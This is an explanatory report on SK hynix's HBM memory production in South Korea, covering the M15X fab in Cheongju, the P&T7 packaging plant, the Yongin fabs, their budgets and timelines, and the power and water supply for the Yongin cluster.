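# SK hynix's HBM factories in South Korea: Cheongju M15X and the Yongin cluster

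## What HBM is and what counts as capacity to make it

SK hynix is a South Korean memory-chip company with factories in Icheon and Cheongju in South Korea and in Wuxi and Dalian in China. In the first quarter of 2026, it was the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside AI processors. It earned 56.4% of worldwide HBM revenue that quarter, according to data from the market researcher IDC cited in SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its US share offering.

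Its lead has shrunk since then. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK hynix at 58% in the first quarter and 50% in the second, while Samsung rose from 21% to 33% and the American maker Micron fell from 21% to 18%. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026), published by the Korean news site iNews24, reports that the research firm Bernstein put Samsung ahead for the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of HBM revenue against SK hynix's $7.6 billion. Bernstein inferred these figures from regional export statistics, so they are rough. Revenue shares also depend on prices, so they are only a limited guide to who ships the most memory.

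SK hynix is expanding at two sites in South Korea. Its M15X fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers) in Cheongju took in its first wafers in early 2026, and the company is building the first of four planned fabs in Yongin. How much HBM these buildings will add depends on the steps between finishing a building and shipping a product, and those steps depend on what HBM is.

DRAM (dynamic random access memory) is the working memory of computers. HBM is a form of DRAM in which several dies (individual chips cut from a wafer) are stacked and wired together vertically. SK hynix also makes NAND, a memory that keeps data without power, but HBM does not use it.

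AI accelerators, the processors that run AI models, can process data faster than ordinary DRAM can supply it. Engineers call this limit the memory wall. HBM eases it by sitting very close to the processor and using a much wider data connection. *Total Recall*, a research note by Naji at the investment bank William Blair, puts the bandwidth of one stack of HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's Blackwell processors, at 1.2 to 1.3 terabytes per second, and that of a stack of its successor, HBM4, at more than 2. A module of DDR5, the ordinary DRAM in current servers and PCs, delivers 50 to 100 gigabytes per second. Reading 24 gigabytes would therefore take at least about a quarter of a second from the DDR5 module and about a fiftieth of a second from the HBM3E stack.

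### From wafer to stack

HBM starts as DRAM wafers, which are silicon discs 12 inches across. In the front end of production, a fab builds circuits on the wafers layer by layer, through several hundred steps of patterning, etching, deposition and implantation. In the back end, assembly and test plants cut the wafers into dies, package them and test them. SK hynix runs such plants in Icheon, Cheongju and Chongqing, China.

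HBM wafers also need through-silicon vias (TSVs), microscopic holes through the silicon with electrodes inside that link each layer to the next. One die can have thousands. A count of fab or packaging capacity may include TSV lines or leave them out, because TSV formation can be classed as either. The process uses fab methods on whole wafers, and SK hynix has been adding TSV capacity at M15, an existing fab in Cheongju. When the company announced M15X in April 2024, it said the site suited HBM because it was close to M15's TSV lines. But its prospectus classes TSV as a packaging technology.

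Next the maker grinds the silicon thin and cuts out the dies. *HBM Capacity Timeline*, an anonymous web page and therefore a weak source, gives a thickness of 30 to 40 microns, much thinner than a sheet of paper. The maker scraps dies that fail inspection or repairs them with a laser. It stacks the good ones on a base die, a logic chip through which data pass to and from the processor. An 8-high stack has eight DRAM dies on top of the base die, and a 12-high stack has twelve. SK hynix injects a liquid into the gaps between the dies and hardens it, which protects the circuits and lets heat escape better than a film between the layers would.

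This stacking and joining, along with the function and reliability tests that follow, is called advanced packaging. It requires a packaging plant with its own machines. Each customer then tests the product under its own strict approval procedures, and SK hynix cannot sell it to that customer in volume until it passes.

### Why HBM takes more wafers per bit

A wafer used for HBM yields far fewer usable bits than one used for ordinary DRAM. The trade ratio is how many times as much wafer capacity HBM needs to produce the same number of bits.

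SK hynix put the ratio at "at least twice" in April 2024. In August 2026, the market researcher TrendForce reported that Micron executive Sumit Sadana had put it at 3 to 1 for HBM3E, meaning Micron gives up about 300 bits of ordinary DRAM to make 100 bits of HBM3E. Another Micron executive, Manish Bhatia, said the ratio was more than three and rising with each generation, according to S&P Global (2026), which would put HBM4 above three. Both were describing Micron's production, and SK hynix's dies and losses may differ, so the public evidence supports only a rough estimate for SK hynix of about three, and probably more for HBM4.

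Part of the cause is that TSVs and the circuits for the wide data connection take up silicon that could otherwise hold memory cells, so the die is larger and fewer dies fit on a wafer. The rest is that yield, the share of products that work, is lower for HBM than for ordinary DRAM, because any layer can fail and one failure can make the good dies around it unusable. If each layer is attached correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, then 0.99 to the twelfth power, or about 89%, of 12-high stacks have every layer attached correctly. At 98% per layer, the figure drops to 78%.

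The two causes multiply:

trade ratio = (wafer area per bit in HBM ÷ wafer area per bit in ordinary DRAM) × (yield of ordinary DRAM ÷ yield of HBM)

For illustration, if HBM dies took twice the area per bit and had two-thirds the yield of ordinary DRAM, the ratio would be three. Because the ratio depends on yield, it can fall within a generation as the maker learns to waste less, even if it rises from one generation to the next. SK hynix reported such progress on its earnings call of 28 October 2026, saying that HBM4 yields had beaten the plan and that it had raised its target (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*).

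A fab that switches from ordinary DRAM to HBM produces fewer bits, which reduces total memory supply. According to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), management warned on the same call that more investment and more fabs do not equal more supply, because HBM uses more production resources and finer manufacturing processes now bring smaller gains in bits.

### The stages from plan to output

A fab project goes through the stages below before it adds to the supply of HBM. Some stages overlap because a company can order machines while builders are still at work, or open one part of a fab while another is still a bare frame.

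| Stage | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Announced plan | The company has named a site, a sum or a date | Whether it will go ahead, and at what size |
| Board approval | The directors have committed a stated sum | Spending outside that sum, often including the equipment |
| Shell | The building stands | Cleanrooms and equipment |
| Cleanroom | Dust-free space is ready for machines | When the machines arrive, and how many |
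| Equipment installed | The fab can process some number of wafers per month | Whether the process works at a good yield |
| Wafer input | Production has begun | Finished chips, which come months later, and their yield |
| Customer approval | A buyer accepts the product | How much the maker can deliver |
| Volume output | Stacks are shipping in quantity | How far output can still rise |

The gap between the first two stages can be very large. SK hynix expects to spend about 600 trillion won (roughly $390 billion) at Yongin, but by July 2026 its board had approved only 31 trillion, all of it for constructing the first fab and none for equipment. The company also warns investors that it may delay or drop announced projects if the market changes.

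A fab's shell has become a weaker sign of coming output than it used to be. SK hynix said on the October call that it was building the frames of its new fabs earlier than planned, but would open the cleanrooms in phases and install equipment and raise production depending on demand. Building a shell early shortens the later wait for capacity but does not commit the company to filling the building.

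Equipment can delay a project even when funding is available. SK hynix depends on a few manufacturers in the Netherlands, the United States and Japan for its key machines, and when demand is high, delivery can take more than a year after an order. The company therefore reserves delivery slots early so that a new cleanroom does not stand empty while machines are on order.

M15X is one example of how long the later intervals take. SK hynix planned to start construction at the end of April 2024 and opened the cleanroom about a year and a half later, in October 2025. Wafer input followed two to six months after that, in the first quarter of 2026. The company expected M15X to reach full capacity at the end of 2026, so the ramp-up from first wafers to full output would take another nine months to a year. M15X is an extension beside an existing fab, though, and a fab on a new site may well take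 longer.

Customer approval follows a separate schedule, because the customer approves a product and the fab may be ready before the product is. 박 (2026) reported in *SK하이닉스 "커스텀 HBM 중요해져…주요 고객과 프로젝트 진행"* that SK hynix delivered samples of HBM4E, the generation after HBM4, in the second quarter of 2026 and that approval was still under way on 28 October, at least about four months later. TrendForce said in June 2026 that SK hynix had difficulty aligning HBM4's data signals, which delayed customer approval and pushed full-scale production to the third quarter. By October, SK hynix said it was shipping its 12-high HBM4 on the schedule agreed with its main customers.

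### Three meanings of capacity

People in the industry use "capacity" for three quantities that can change independently. Cleanroom space limits how many machines a plant can hold. Wafers per month, the usual measure for a fab, is the number of wafers the installed machines can process. The third quantity is the number of finished HBM stacks available for accelerator makers to buy.

A cleanroom without equipment adds space to a fab but produces no wafers or HBM stacks. SK hynix lists its projects by the date each cleanroom opens and notes that these dates exclude equipment installation. The company expects to open the first cleanroom at Yongin in early 2027, but the opening alone will not increase memory production.

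P&T7, the packaging plant SK hynix is building in Cheongju, will make no wafers, so it adds nothing to wafers per month. It can still raise the number of HBM stacks if the fabs produce more good dies than the existing packaging lines can handle. If dies are scarce, P&T7 will have spare capacity until the fabs supply more. HBM output is the smaller of the number of stacks the available dies would fill and the number the packaging lines can complete.

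Wafers per month can also mislead because a DRAM wafer need not become HBM. According to markinstitute's blog post *The Memory Misread*, the industry measures HBM capacity at the TSV and packaging step because, before that step, the maker can still sell the wafer as ordinary DRAM. A blog post is weak evidence for a claim about industry practice, but TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) does track TSV processing capacity and HBM output separately.

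In SK hynix's prospectus, the research firm Gartner estimates that HBM sold for more than five times the price of ordinary DRAM per gigabyte in 2025. But Gartner also forecast that ordinary DRAM would cost about three times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as a year before, which would remove much of the financial incentive to make HBM instead. TrendForce found that SK hynix moved some capacity to ordinary server and low-power DRAM during the HBM4 delay. SK hynix describes M15X as a fab "primarily" for HBM and high-performance DRAM, without specifying the split between the two.

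Even a count of finished stacks needs to be read alongside the amount of memory in each stack. Some customers want to move from 12-high to 8-high stacks. SK hynix attributes this to the shortage, saying they would rather have more stacks so they can build more accelerators. Two 12-high stacks use 24 dies, enough for three 8-high stacks, so the number of stacks can rise by half with no increase in total memory. When customers move from 12-high HBM4 to 8-high HBM4E, each die also holds more data, which SK hynix expects to offset a good part of the memory lost by using fewer layers.

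## What has been approved, built and started at Cheongju and Yongin

SK hynix has five projects at the two sites, and by December 2026 only M15X was processing wafers. M15X in Cheongju and the first two Yongin fabs, Y1 and Y2, are for DRAM. P&T7 is a packaging plant, and M17 is a planned NAND fab. A trillion won was worth about $650 million in late June 2026.

| Project | Product | Sum approved (trillion won) | Original date | Current date | Stage reached |
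|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M15X, Cheongju | HBM and other DRAM | 5.3 for construction; over 20 planned in all | Building complete November 2025; mass production third quarter of 2026 | Cleanroom opened October 2025; wafer input began first quarter of 2026 | In production, with output rising |
| P&T7, Cheongju | Packaging and testing, mainly of AI memory | 19, including equipment | Complete end of 2027 | Test line October 2027; packaging line February 2028 | Under construction since April 2026 |
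| M17, Cheongju | NAND | 19.1 | First cleanroom first half of 2029 | First cleanroom December 2028 | Approved; construction due to start February 2027 |
| Y1, Yongin | DRAM | 31, excluding equipment | First cleanroom May 2027 | First cleanroom February 2027 | First half of the building about 85% complete |
| Y2, Yongin | HBM and other DRAM | 35.2 | First cleanroom June 2029 | Unchanged | Approved; construction due to start July 2027 |

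### M15X, the fab already running

SK hynix's board approved M15X in April 2024. The company set aside about 5.3 trillion won for the building, roughly a quarter of the more than 20 trillion won it planned to spend in total as it gradually added equipment.

The project has run slightly ahead of its original timetable. The cleanroom opened a month before the building was originally due to be completed. Mass production was originally due in the third quarter of 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Invests 103 Trillion Won Over 5 Years*, but wafers were already entering the fab in the first quarter. On the July 2026 earnings call, management said it was bringing mass production forward again (Song and Choi, 2026, *Investment to Reach the High 40 Trillion Won Range This Year*).

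M15X started with 1b DRAM, the fifth generation of the industry's 10-nanometre-class processes. SK hynix and Micron use 1b dies in HBM4, while Samsung chose the newer 1c generation, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Launches M15 Pilot Line for 1b DRAM Production* (2025). By starting with 1b, SK hynix avoided bringing up a new fab and a new DRAM generation for HBM4 at the same time.

The number of wafers M15X now processes is uncertain because the available counts come from the press, not the company. TrendForce's report gave an initial target of 10,000 wafers a month. A news article that SemiWiki (2026) reposted in March put capacity at that level in 2025. Since production wafers entered the fab only in 2026, this figure probably describes installed machines or the pilot line. Borecraft's *Two gas-room fires in twelve days at SK Hynix’s HBM fab*, a blog post from the summer of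 2026, gives a plan of about 40,000 wafers a month in the second half of that year and 80,000 in 2027, with lines for 1c DRAM and HBM4E to follow. Those are the most recent figures for M15X itself, but they are targets from a weak source, and there is no confirmed count of how many wafers a month the fab had reached by December.

Two fires in June 2026 raised the question of whether M15X had lost output. On 1 June a fire broke out in a sixth-floor gas room that connects M15X with M15, the neighbouring fab. The fire released a small amount of fluorine, a toxic gas, and seven workers went to hospital. On 12 June a second fire started in a gas room on the second floor of M15X, apparently while workers were mixing fluorine and nitrogen. Sprinklers put it out within about ten minutes, and the fire department found no leak, according to Herald Business. Eight workers who felt dizzy went to the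 company's on-site hospital, and SK hynix evacuated about 4,000 employees.

SK hynix denied any loss of production after both fires. Tom's Hardware's *Seven hospitalized after toxic gas fire at SK hynix advanced memory plant* reports that, after the first, an official told the news agency Yonhap that equipment was running normally and production would continue without disruption. After the second, iNews24 reported around midday that the company was still checking the effect on its machines, while Herald Business quoted an official who said they remained in normal operation. These are early statements from an interested party. Still, SK hynix sped up the same fab's schedule in July, which it would have been unlikely to do with serious damage to repair, so any loss was probably small. The investigation into the first fire reportedly did not firmly establish its cause, which leaves some risk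 of another.

### P&T7 turns M15X's wafers into HBM

SK hynix already has packaging lines in Icheon and at an older Cheongju plant, P&T3, so M15X could start without P&T7. But as M15X's output rises, those lines have more dies to package.

In January 2026, SK hynix decided to build P&T7, a packaging fab in Cheongju. According to Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix to Build 19 Trillion Won Advanced Packaging Fab in Cheongju*, the company said packaging works best close to the fab because this helps with integration, logistics and stable operation. It also cited the government's aim to spread industry beyond the Seoul region, so the choice of Cheongju was partly political.

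The plant will have about 150,000 square metres of cleanroom on ten floors, seven for wafer testing and three for wafer-level packaging, which machines perform on whole wafers. Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Breaks Ground on New 'P&T7' Fab in Cheongju* gives October 2027 as the target for the test line and February 2028 for the packaging line. SK hynix still gives the end of 2027 as the plant's completion date, but the February 2028 date matters more for HBM because stacks cannot leave P&T7 without the packaging line.

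P&T7 will not be fully equipped by February 2028. SK hynix told investors in July 2026 that it would have spent only about 2.7 trillion of the 19 trillion won by the end of 2027. It expects to spend 13.6 trillion, more than 70% of the total, in 2029 and 2030. The 19 trillion includes equipment, so SK hynix will probably install the plant's machines over several years. P&T7 could therefore open on time but add little packaging capacity at first.

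### Why M17 adds no HBM

M17 will make NAND, which HBM does not use. SK hynix is building the fab for enterprise solid-state drives, the storage devices used in data centres. Demand for them is growing partly because AI systems store intermediate results instead of recomputing them.

The board approved M17 on 7 August 2026, together with Y2. *SK hynix to Invest 54 Trillion Won in Yongin and Cheongju* (Song, 2026) reports that construction should start in February 2027 and that spending will run to April 2031. SK hynix expects to build quickly because it already has the land, power and water, and because M17 can share operations with the existing NAND fabs M11, M12 and M15.

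M17 accounts for 35% of the 54.3 trillion won that the board approved that day. The longer-term plan for Cheongju allocates 80 trillion of its 100 trillion won to M17 and the other 20 trillion to P&T7, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Unveils KRW 100T Cheongju Investment* (2026). Counting the whole plan as HBM spending would therefore overstate that spending fivefold.

### Y1 and Y2, the first fabs at Yongin

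Y1 will have two shells and six cleanrooms. SK hynix committed 9.4 trillion won in July 2024 for the first cleanroom and its part of the building, and 21.6 trillion won in February 2026 for the rest. With the second commitment, it also moved the first cleanroom forward from May to February 2027. The total of 31 trillion won covers only construction, as SK hynix noted at the time.

Progress reports on Y1 are easy to misread because the word "phase" has two uses. SK hynix counts six phases, one for each cleanroom. In reports from the building site, there are only two, one for each shell. The first of these two is half of the main structure, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix to Begin Construction of Phase 2 of Yongin Fab 1*.

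The latest figures evidently use the site's two-phase count. 이 (2026), in *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다*, reported that the first phase was 85.58% complete at the start of November 2026, with its frame finished and work continuing on interiors and electrical systems. Work on the second phase began in April, and by November its foundation piles were finished and its frame was starting to rise. SK hynix aims to complete it in June 2028. The 85% therefore refers to half of the fab. Only one of the six cleanrooms is due to open in February, and the company expects the last to open by the end of 2030.

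The first production wafers are expected in the fourth quarter of 2027, eight to ten months after the cleanroom opens. By July 2026, SK hynix had begun ordering machines, enough for about 20,000 wafers a month, according to *SK Hynix reportedly starts ordering equipment for Yongin fab* (Wang, 2026).

Y2 exists only as an approved plan. The Investor reported that it will have about 1.13 million square metres of floor space and make HBM and other new DRAM. SK hynix will spread its spending on the fab through October 2031. The 35.2 trillion won also pays for buildings that process no wafers, including a staff support building and a research and development centre (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스, 용인 Y2·청주 M17에 54조원 투자*). These buildings may help explain why Y2 costs more than Y1. SK hynix has not made clear whether the sum includes any production equipment, but it is so close to Y1's construction budget that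 it probably leaves out most or all of the machines.

### How 120 trillion won became 600 trillion

In April 2024 SK hynix expected to invest about 120 trillion won at Yongin, but by November 2025 the figure had risen to 600 trillion won. SK Group, the conglomerate that SK hynix belongs to, attributed the increase to demand for HBM and more advanced manufacturing processes, according to Asia Business Daily's *Yongin Cluster Investment to Expand to 600 Trillion Won*.

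SK hynix later gave inflation and a South Korean law on strategic industries as further reasons. The law now allows the company a ratio of floor area to land area of up to 1.4 times the normal limit, which makes room for more cleanroom space on the same site.

The change in floor area can explain only a small part of the increase. If costs rose in proportion to floor area, a factor of 1.4 would take 120 trillion won to 168 trillion. Reaching 600 trillion would take a further factor of about 3.6. More expensive processes and inflation presumably account for much of that, but SK hynix has not published a breakdown. It also did not list what the 120 trillion covered when it repeated the figure in 2024, so part of the increase may come from counting more items.

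SK hynix told US investors in July 2026 that the 600 trillion won covers land, the construction of four fabs, the purchase and installation of equipment, and related expenses. The company's February 2026 announcement has a note excluding equipment directly after a passage about the growing Yongin budget, but that note appears to refer to the 31 trillion won for Y1.

A rough comparison with M15X shows that 600 trillion won is plausible for four equipped fabs but far too large for four empty ones. The approved budgets for Y1 and Y2 average about 33 trillion won. If all four fabs cost that much to build, and construction were about a quarter of the total cost, as at M15X, the site would cost around 500 trillion won. The comparison is loose because M15X is an extension on a developed site.

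### The fourth fab by 2033

On 29 June 2026 SK hynix announced that it would finish the fourth Yongin fab by 2033 instead of 2045, with the Yongin budget unchanged at 600 trillion won. It attributed the change to demand, forecasting that investment in AI data centres would rise from $466 billion in 2025 to $3.379 trillion in 2030 (Song, 2026, *SK hynix to Invest 1,100 Trillion Won*). It also warned that even the faster construction would not meet the demand it projected (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). The forecast is weak evidence that the demand will arrive, because SK hynix benefits if customers and investors believe it, and the company made it shortly before selling shares.

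Song says construction of all four fabs will be complete by 2033, with equipment following gradually. SK hynix gave investors a more limited target of completing the fourth fab's first cleanroom by that year. If the fourth fab has several cleanrooms, as Y1 does, most of them could still be unfinished in 2033.

On that reading, the timetable is demanding but consistent with the dates for the first two fabs. Y2's first cleanroom is due 28 months after Y1's, and SK hynix would need an average gap of 27 months to open the first cleanrooms of two more fabs by the end of 2033. The company has published no separate dates for the third fab, and its board has not approved construction of the third or fourth.

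### Approved money and planned money

The total announced in June was 1,100 trillion won, made up of the 600 trillion for Yongin, the 100 trillion for Cheongju and 400 trillion for a new group of memory fabs in southwestern South Korea. SK hynix had not chosen a site in the southwest or set an opening date.

SK hynix has so far committed 104.3 trillion won of the planned 1,100 trillion, less than a tenth. The board has approved 66.2 trillion for Y1 and Y2 at Yongin, or 11% of the plan for that site. M17 and P&T7 at Cheongju account for the other 38.1 trillion, or 38% of the plan there. These figures exclude M15X because its budget predates the plan.

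Actual spending was lower still, at 4.4 trillion won for building Y1 and 0.1 trillion for P&T7 by the end of May 2026. Low spending is normal at this stage and does not mean that the company is behind schedule. Because spending has been low, SK hynix can still change most of the plan at little cost.

The company intends to adjust the amount and timing to market demand and long-term customer contracts. It expected to invest in the high 40 trillions of won in 2026 across all its operations. At that rate, spending 1,100 trillion won would take more than twenty years. SK hynix also aims to keep capital spending at around 35% of sales, averaged over three years, so a long fall in memory prices would reduce how much it could spend under this policy.

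In July 2026, SK hynix also raised funds by offering 17.79 million new shares in the United States, equal to about 2.5% of its existing shares. Based on the share price just before the sale, it expected to receive about $28 billion (about 43 trillion won) after costs, close to a full year of investment at the 2026 rate.

SK hynix assigned the proceeds to the remaining 45.5 trillion won cost of Y1 and P&T7 and to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. It expected the scanners to cost 11.9 trillion won and arrive by December 2027. The offering would pay for about three-quarters of the total, and the rest would come from operating cash, borrowing and other funds. Y2 and M17 were not included because the board approved them a month later.

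## Whether Yongin has the power and water it needs

Yongin is to have two large chip complexes, and published figures for power and water often combine them. SK hynix is building its four fabs in the Yongin general industrial complex, in Wonsam township. Samsung plans six fabs in a separate national industrial complex nearby and aims to start operating the first in October 2029, according to *용인 과학축제에 펼쳐진 '반도체 도시'…삼성전자 팹 2029년 가동* (박, 2026).

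At full size, the two complexes will need about 15 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, 6 GW for SK hynix and 9 GW for Samsung, as 황 (2026) reported in *한전, 호남 반도체 산단 전력망 연내 6GW 확정 추진⋯용인도 내년 완료*. SK hynix has secured about half of its 6 GW, enough for roughly two fabs. Utilities are therefore unlikely to delay the first cleanroom, due in February 2027, but they could delay the third and fourth fabs.

### What an interruption costs

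Fabs run day and night, and their cleanrooms must stay at a constant temperature and humidity. A one-degree drop can disrupt production, and a stoppage of about two minutes can cost around 10 billion won ($6.5 million), according to the Asia Business Daily's *SK E&S and Jungbu Power Receive Final Approval for 'Yongin Semiconductor Cluster'*. SK hynix therefore cannot plan to switch machines off when the grid is short of power.

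Fabs also need an uninterrupted supply of water. They clean wafers with ultrapure water, which is treated to remove almost all particles, minerals and microbes. Even a fab finished early will start late if its power lines and water pipes are not ready, as 권 (2026) points out in *전남광주시, 삼성 평택 두 번째 방문…전력·용수가 호남 반도체 변수*.

### Electricity for two fabs now and two later

If SK hynix's four fabs need equal amounts of power, each will use 1.5 GW, slightly more than a large nuclear reactor produces. Most of the power will come through the grid of Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), the state-controlled utility.

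| Source | Capacity | Date | Who builds and pays | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line between the Sinanseong and Dongyongin substations | First stage; about 3 GW secured | July 2026 | KEPCO builds | Supplying power |
| Extra lines near the complex | Second stage | 2031 | KEPCO builds; cost-sharing principles agreed | Under contract |
| Supply route from the east coast | Second stage | 2032 | KEPCO builds; cost-sharing principles agreed | Under contract |
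| Cables under provincial road 318 | 3 GW | Under discussion in May 2026 | KEPCO lays cables; Gyeonggi Province provides road and land; cost split unsettled in May 2026 | Memorandum signed January 2026 |
| Gas-fired plant | 1.05 GW | Originally second half of 2026 | SK E&S and Korea Midland Power | Approved August 2024; not yet under construction in August 2025 |

The road cables may be the same project as the extra lines due in 2031, since both would run near the complex and serve the second stage. Adding these capacities together could therefore count the same project twice.

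The first line began supplying the site in July 2026, seven months before the first cleanroom is due, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Ministry, Jeonnam-Gwangju Integrated Metropolitan City, KEPCO, and Corporations Participate*.

Sources disagree on whether SK hynix is still short of power. 황 reported in October 2026 that KEPCO had contracted in 2021 and 2024 to supply all 6 GW. But in January, Gyeonggi Province, which includes Yongin, said the company was 3 GW short, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Solution Found for Power Supply*. Both can be right if the province left out power that KEPCO had promised but had no accepted route to deliver. 황 notes that a contract does not guarantee supply, because when lines and substations are completed depends on permits and on the progress of the fabs.

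The province's 3 GW is therefore the better estimate of how much power SK hynix can rely on before 2031. The July connection was for initial supply only, so it may not be able to carry that much today.

The route was missing largely because residents strongly opposed the transmission towers the government first considered. In July 2025 Gyeonggi's governor, Kim Dong-yeon, proposed burying the cables under road 318, where the province is building and widening a 27-kilometre section between Yongin and Icheon. Under the January 2026 memorandum, the province will secure the land and pave the road while KEPCO builds the underground grid. The province expects this to shorten the roadworks by five years and cut project costs by 30%.

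Those savings are estimates by the plan's sponsor. The Asia Business Daily's *Clearing the Path for Yongin Semiconductor Cluster* reported that in May 2026 the two sides had not yet signed an agreement to carry out the work and were still discussing how to settle costs, when to order the basic design and when to start construction.

On 12 August 2026, SK hynix and KEPCO revised their 2024 contract to bring the second stage forward; the table gives the 2031 and 2032 dates. The agreements signed that day also set out principles for sharing costs, according to Kim (2026) in *KEPCO, SamsungElectronics, and SK Hanik Form ‘One Team’ Partnership*.

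SK hynix may have to pay a large part of the grid costs. 안 (2026) reported in *호남 반도체, 전력망 비용은 삼전·하닉 몫?* that KEPCO will bear less than 20% of the first-stage grid costs at the new chip complex in the southwest and leave the rest to Samsung and SK hynix. KEPCO had also asked the two companies to prepay about 25 trillion won in electricity bills, which its president described as a way to reduce its debts, but they refused. KEPCO has much else to build under a national grid plan that Financial News' *Yongin Semiconductor Cluster Power Shortage Resolved* (2025) puts at 72.8 trillion won.

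### The gas-fired plant

SK E&S (SK Group's gas business) and the power producer Korea Midland Power plan to build a plant inside the complex that burns liquefied natural gas to supply both electricity and heat. It could heat all four fabs. The heat is expected to cost about 15% less than heat from boilers, and SK hynix would save more than 150 billion won a year.

The government was at first unconvinced that the fabs needed the gas plant. In April 2024 a senior industry ministry official said there would be no problem with power or heat without it, according to the Asia Business Daily's *SK E&S LNG Power Plant Not Allowed*. The ministry gave final approval less than four months later. The new plant is to replace an ageing one at Boryeong, Sharma reports in *South Korea approves 1.05GW gas power plant for Yongin Semiconductor Cluster*, so it mainly moves generating capacity closer to the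 fabs rather than adding to the national total.

The cluster's power station will probably miss its original date. In August 2025 Global Energy Monitor's *Yongin Semiconductor Cluster power station* still listed it as in pre-construction, and a plant of this size usually takes two years or more to build. SK ecoplant, SK Group's construction company, names its affiliate SK ecoengineering as the contractor, but that doesn't show how far the work has progressed.

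### Water from the Namhan River and Paldang Dam

SK hynix's first large water supply is a pipeline that draws from the Namhan River near Yeoju, a city east of Yongin. *서남권 800조 반도체 5년내 조성?* (김, 2026) gives its capacity as 265,000 tonnes a day.

The government expects four memory fabs at the southwestern complex to need 6.3 GW of power and 650,000 tonnes of water a day. At the same ratio of water to power, SK hynix's four Yongin fabs would need roughly 620,000 tonnes a day. The first pipeline would supply about 43% of that, enough for somewhat less than two fabs. SK hynix could lower its demand by reusing more water. It saved an average of 170,000 tonnes a day in 2025 through lower consumption and reuse, according to *SK hynix Saves 170,000 Metric Tons of Water Per Day* (Song, 2026).

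The city of Yeoju nearly stopped the pipeline. Its mayor, Lee Choong-woo, refused to let SK hynix lay the underground pipes unless the company met certain conditions, and the city demanded more compensation, according to K-ERC's *SK hynix’s W122tr chip cluster project hits snag over water dispute*. Yeoju had leverage because the project needed its consent, even though the fabs would be elsewhere.

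The government, SK hynix and Yeoju settled the dispute with a memorandum of understanding on 21 November 2022. Daum's *SK hynix reaches settlement in chip cluster dispute* reported that the agreement allowed the company to proceed as planned.

A government project will supply more water to both complexes. It is to deliver up to 1.072 million tonnes a day, starting with 310,000 tonnes a day through a 47-kilometre pipeline from Paldang Dam. Construction began on 18 September 2026, as 이 (2026) reported in *용인 반도체 산단 '물길' 뚫는다…하루 107만톤 공급망 구축 본격화*. To save time, the government started with the section that already had its design and permits and will begin the others when they are ready.

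Together with SK hynix's own pipeline, the project would bring the supply for both complexes to about 1.34 million tonnes a day. In June 2026 the climate and energy minister, Kim Sung-hwan, promised Yongin 1.5 million. He may have been rounding up, or reclaimed sewage may have to supply the remaining 160,000 or so tonnes a day.

Reclaimed water can take years to arrive. A Cheongju plant designed for only 35,000 tonnes a day took 42 months from launch to the start of construction, including 15 months for a feasibility study, according to 권 (2026), in *한경협 "반도체 팹은 속도전인데 도로·용수 더디다"…41건 개선 건의*. The Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, has asked the government to cut the time from launch to construction to 18 months or less for advanced industries.

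On-site facilities are nearly ready for the first half of Y1. At the start of November 2026, the phase 1 wastewater treatment plant and underground water storage were each more than 99% complete and in testing, 이 reported. The central utility building was about 90% complete. According to iNews24, most of the complex's remaining infrastructure should be finished around October 2027, when the first production wafers are due.

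### The dispute over moving fabs to the southwest

The shortage of power near Seoul has contributed to a dispute over whether chipmakers should build in the southwest, where renewable power is more plentiful. The main argument for the southwest is that fabs near power plants need fewer long transmission lines, which would reduce the burden on people who live beside them. KEPCO's 2025 grid plan schedules lines from the southwest to the Seoul region for 2031, 2036 and 2038, according to Financial News.

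Some objections to chip fabs in Yongin concern Samsung's site. 정 (2026), in *용인 반도체 산업단지는 누굴 밀어내고 지어지나*, writes about people the national complex would displace, including villagers in Idong. Greenpeace and the climate group Solutions for Our Climate, in *용인 반도체 클러스터, 재생에너지로 경쟁력을 높이다* (2025), object to 3 GW of gas-fired plants for Samsung. They estimate that the plants would emit at least 9.77 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, and they warn of harm to residents' health from fine dust. They propose contracts for renewable power instead, which would address both concerns without relocating the fabs.

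The argument about emissions also applies to SK hynix's gas plant, though that plant has about a third of the capacity. Objections to transmission towers apply to SK hynix directly, and Gyeonggi Province's answer is to bury the cables. In November 2025, the province also signed an agreement with SK hynix and Samsung to expand the use of renewable energy, according to the industry association SEMI (2025). Lee Ki-bok, president of the Korean Nuclear Society, told the local newspaper 용인시민신문 that small modular reactors could end the conflict over gas plants and towers. South Korea has none in commercial operation, so they could hardly help by 2033.

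On 29 June 2026 SK hynix adopted a plan to build in both Yongin and the southwest instead of choosing between them, and it did not cut its Yongin budget. Song reported that the company chose the southwest for its land and its potential for power and water supply. The same day, the minister promised timely utilities for both places.

Since then the two regions have competed for state support. SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, asked the government to extend a new semiconductor law's support to Yongin. President Lee Jae-myung promised active support for clusters outside the Seoul region but said only that the government would consider the request for Yongin, according to 박 (2026), in *곽노정 "용인도 특별법 적용을"…이재명 "지방 우선 지원"*. Two days later Yongin's mayor, Lee Sang-il, said the city would focus on getting both complexes designated as semiconductor clusters under the law, 김 (2026) reported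 in *첫 결재부터 반도체로 직행…이상일 용인시장, 클러스터 속도전*.

The southwest does not have spare power and water ready for new fabs. KEPCO aims to supply the first 3 GW from 2029 and was still negotiating the second 3 GW in October 2026. The water plan depends partly on enlarging dams. SK hynix could build in the region instead if power and water for the third and fourth Yongin fabs fall far behind schedule, but the region also competes with Yongin for KEPCO's money and staff. Moving Y1 is no longer realistic because half of the building is nearly complete and power is already connected.

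### Whether the utilities fit the 2033 target

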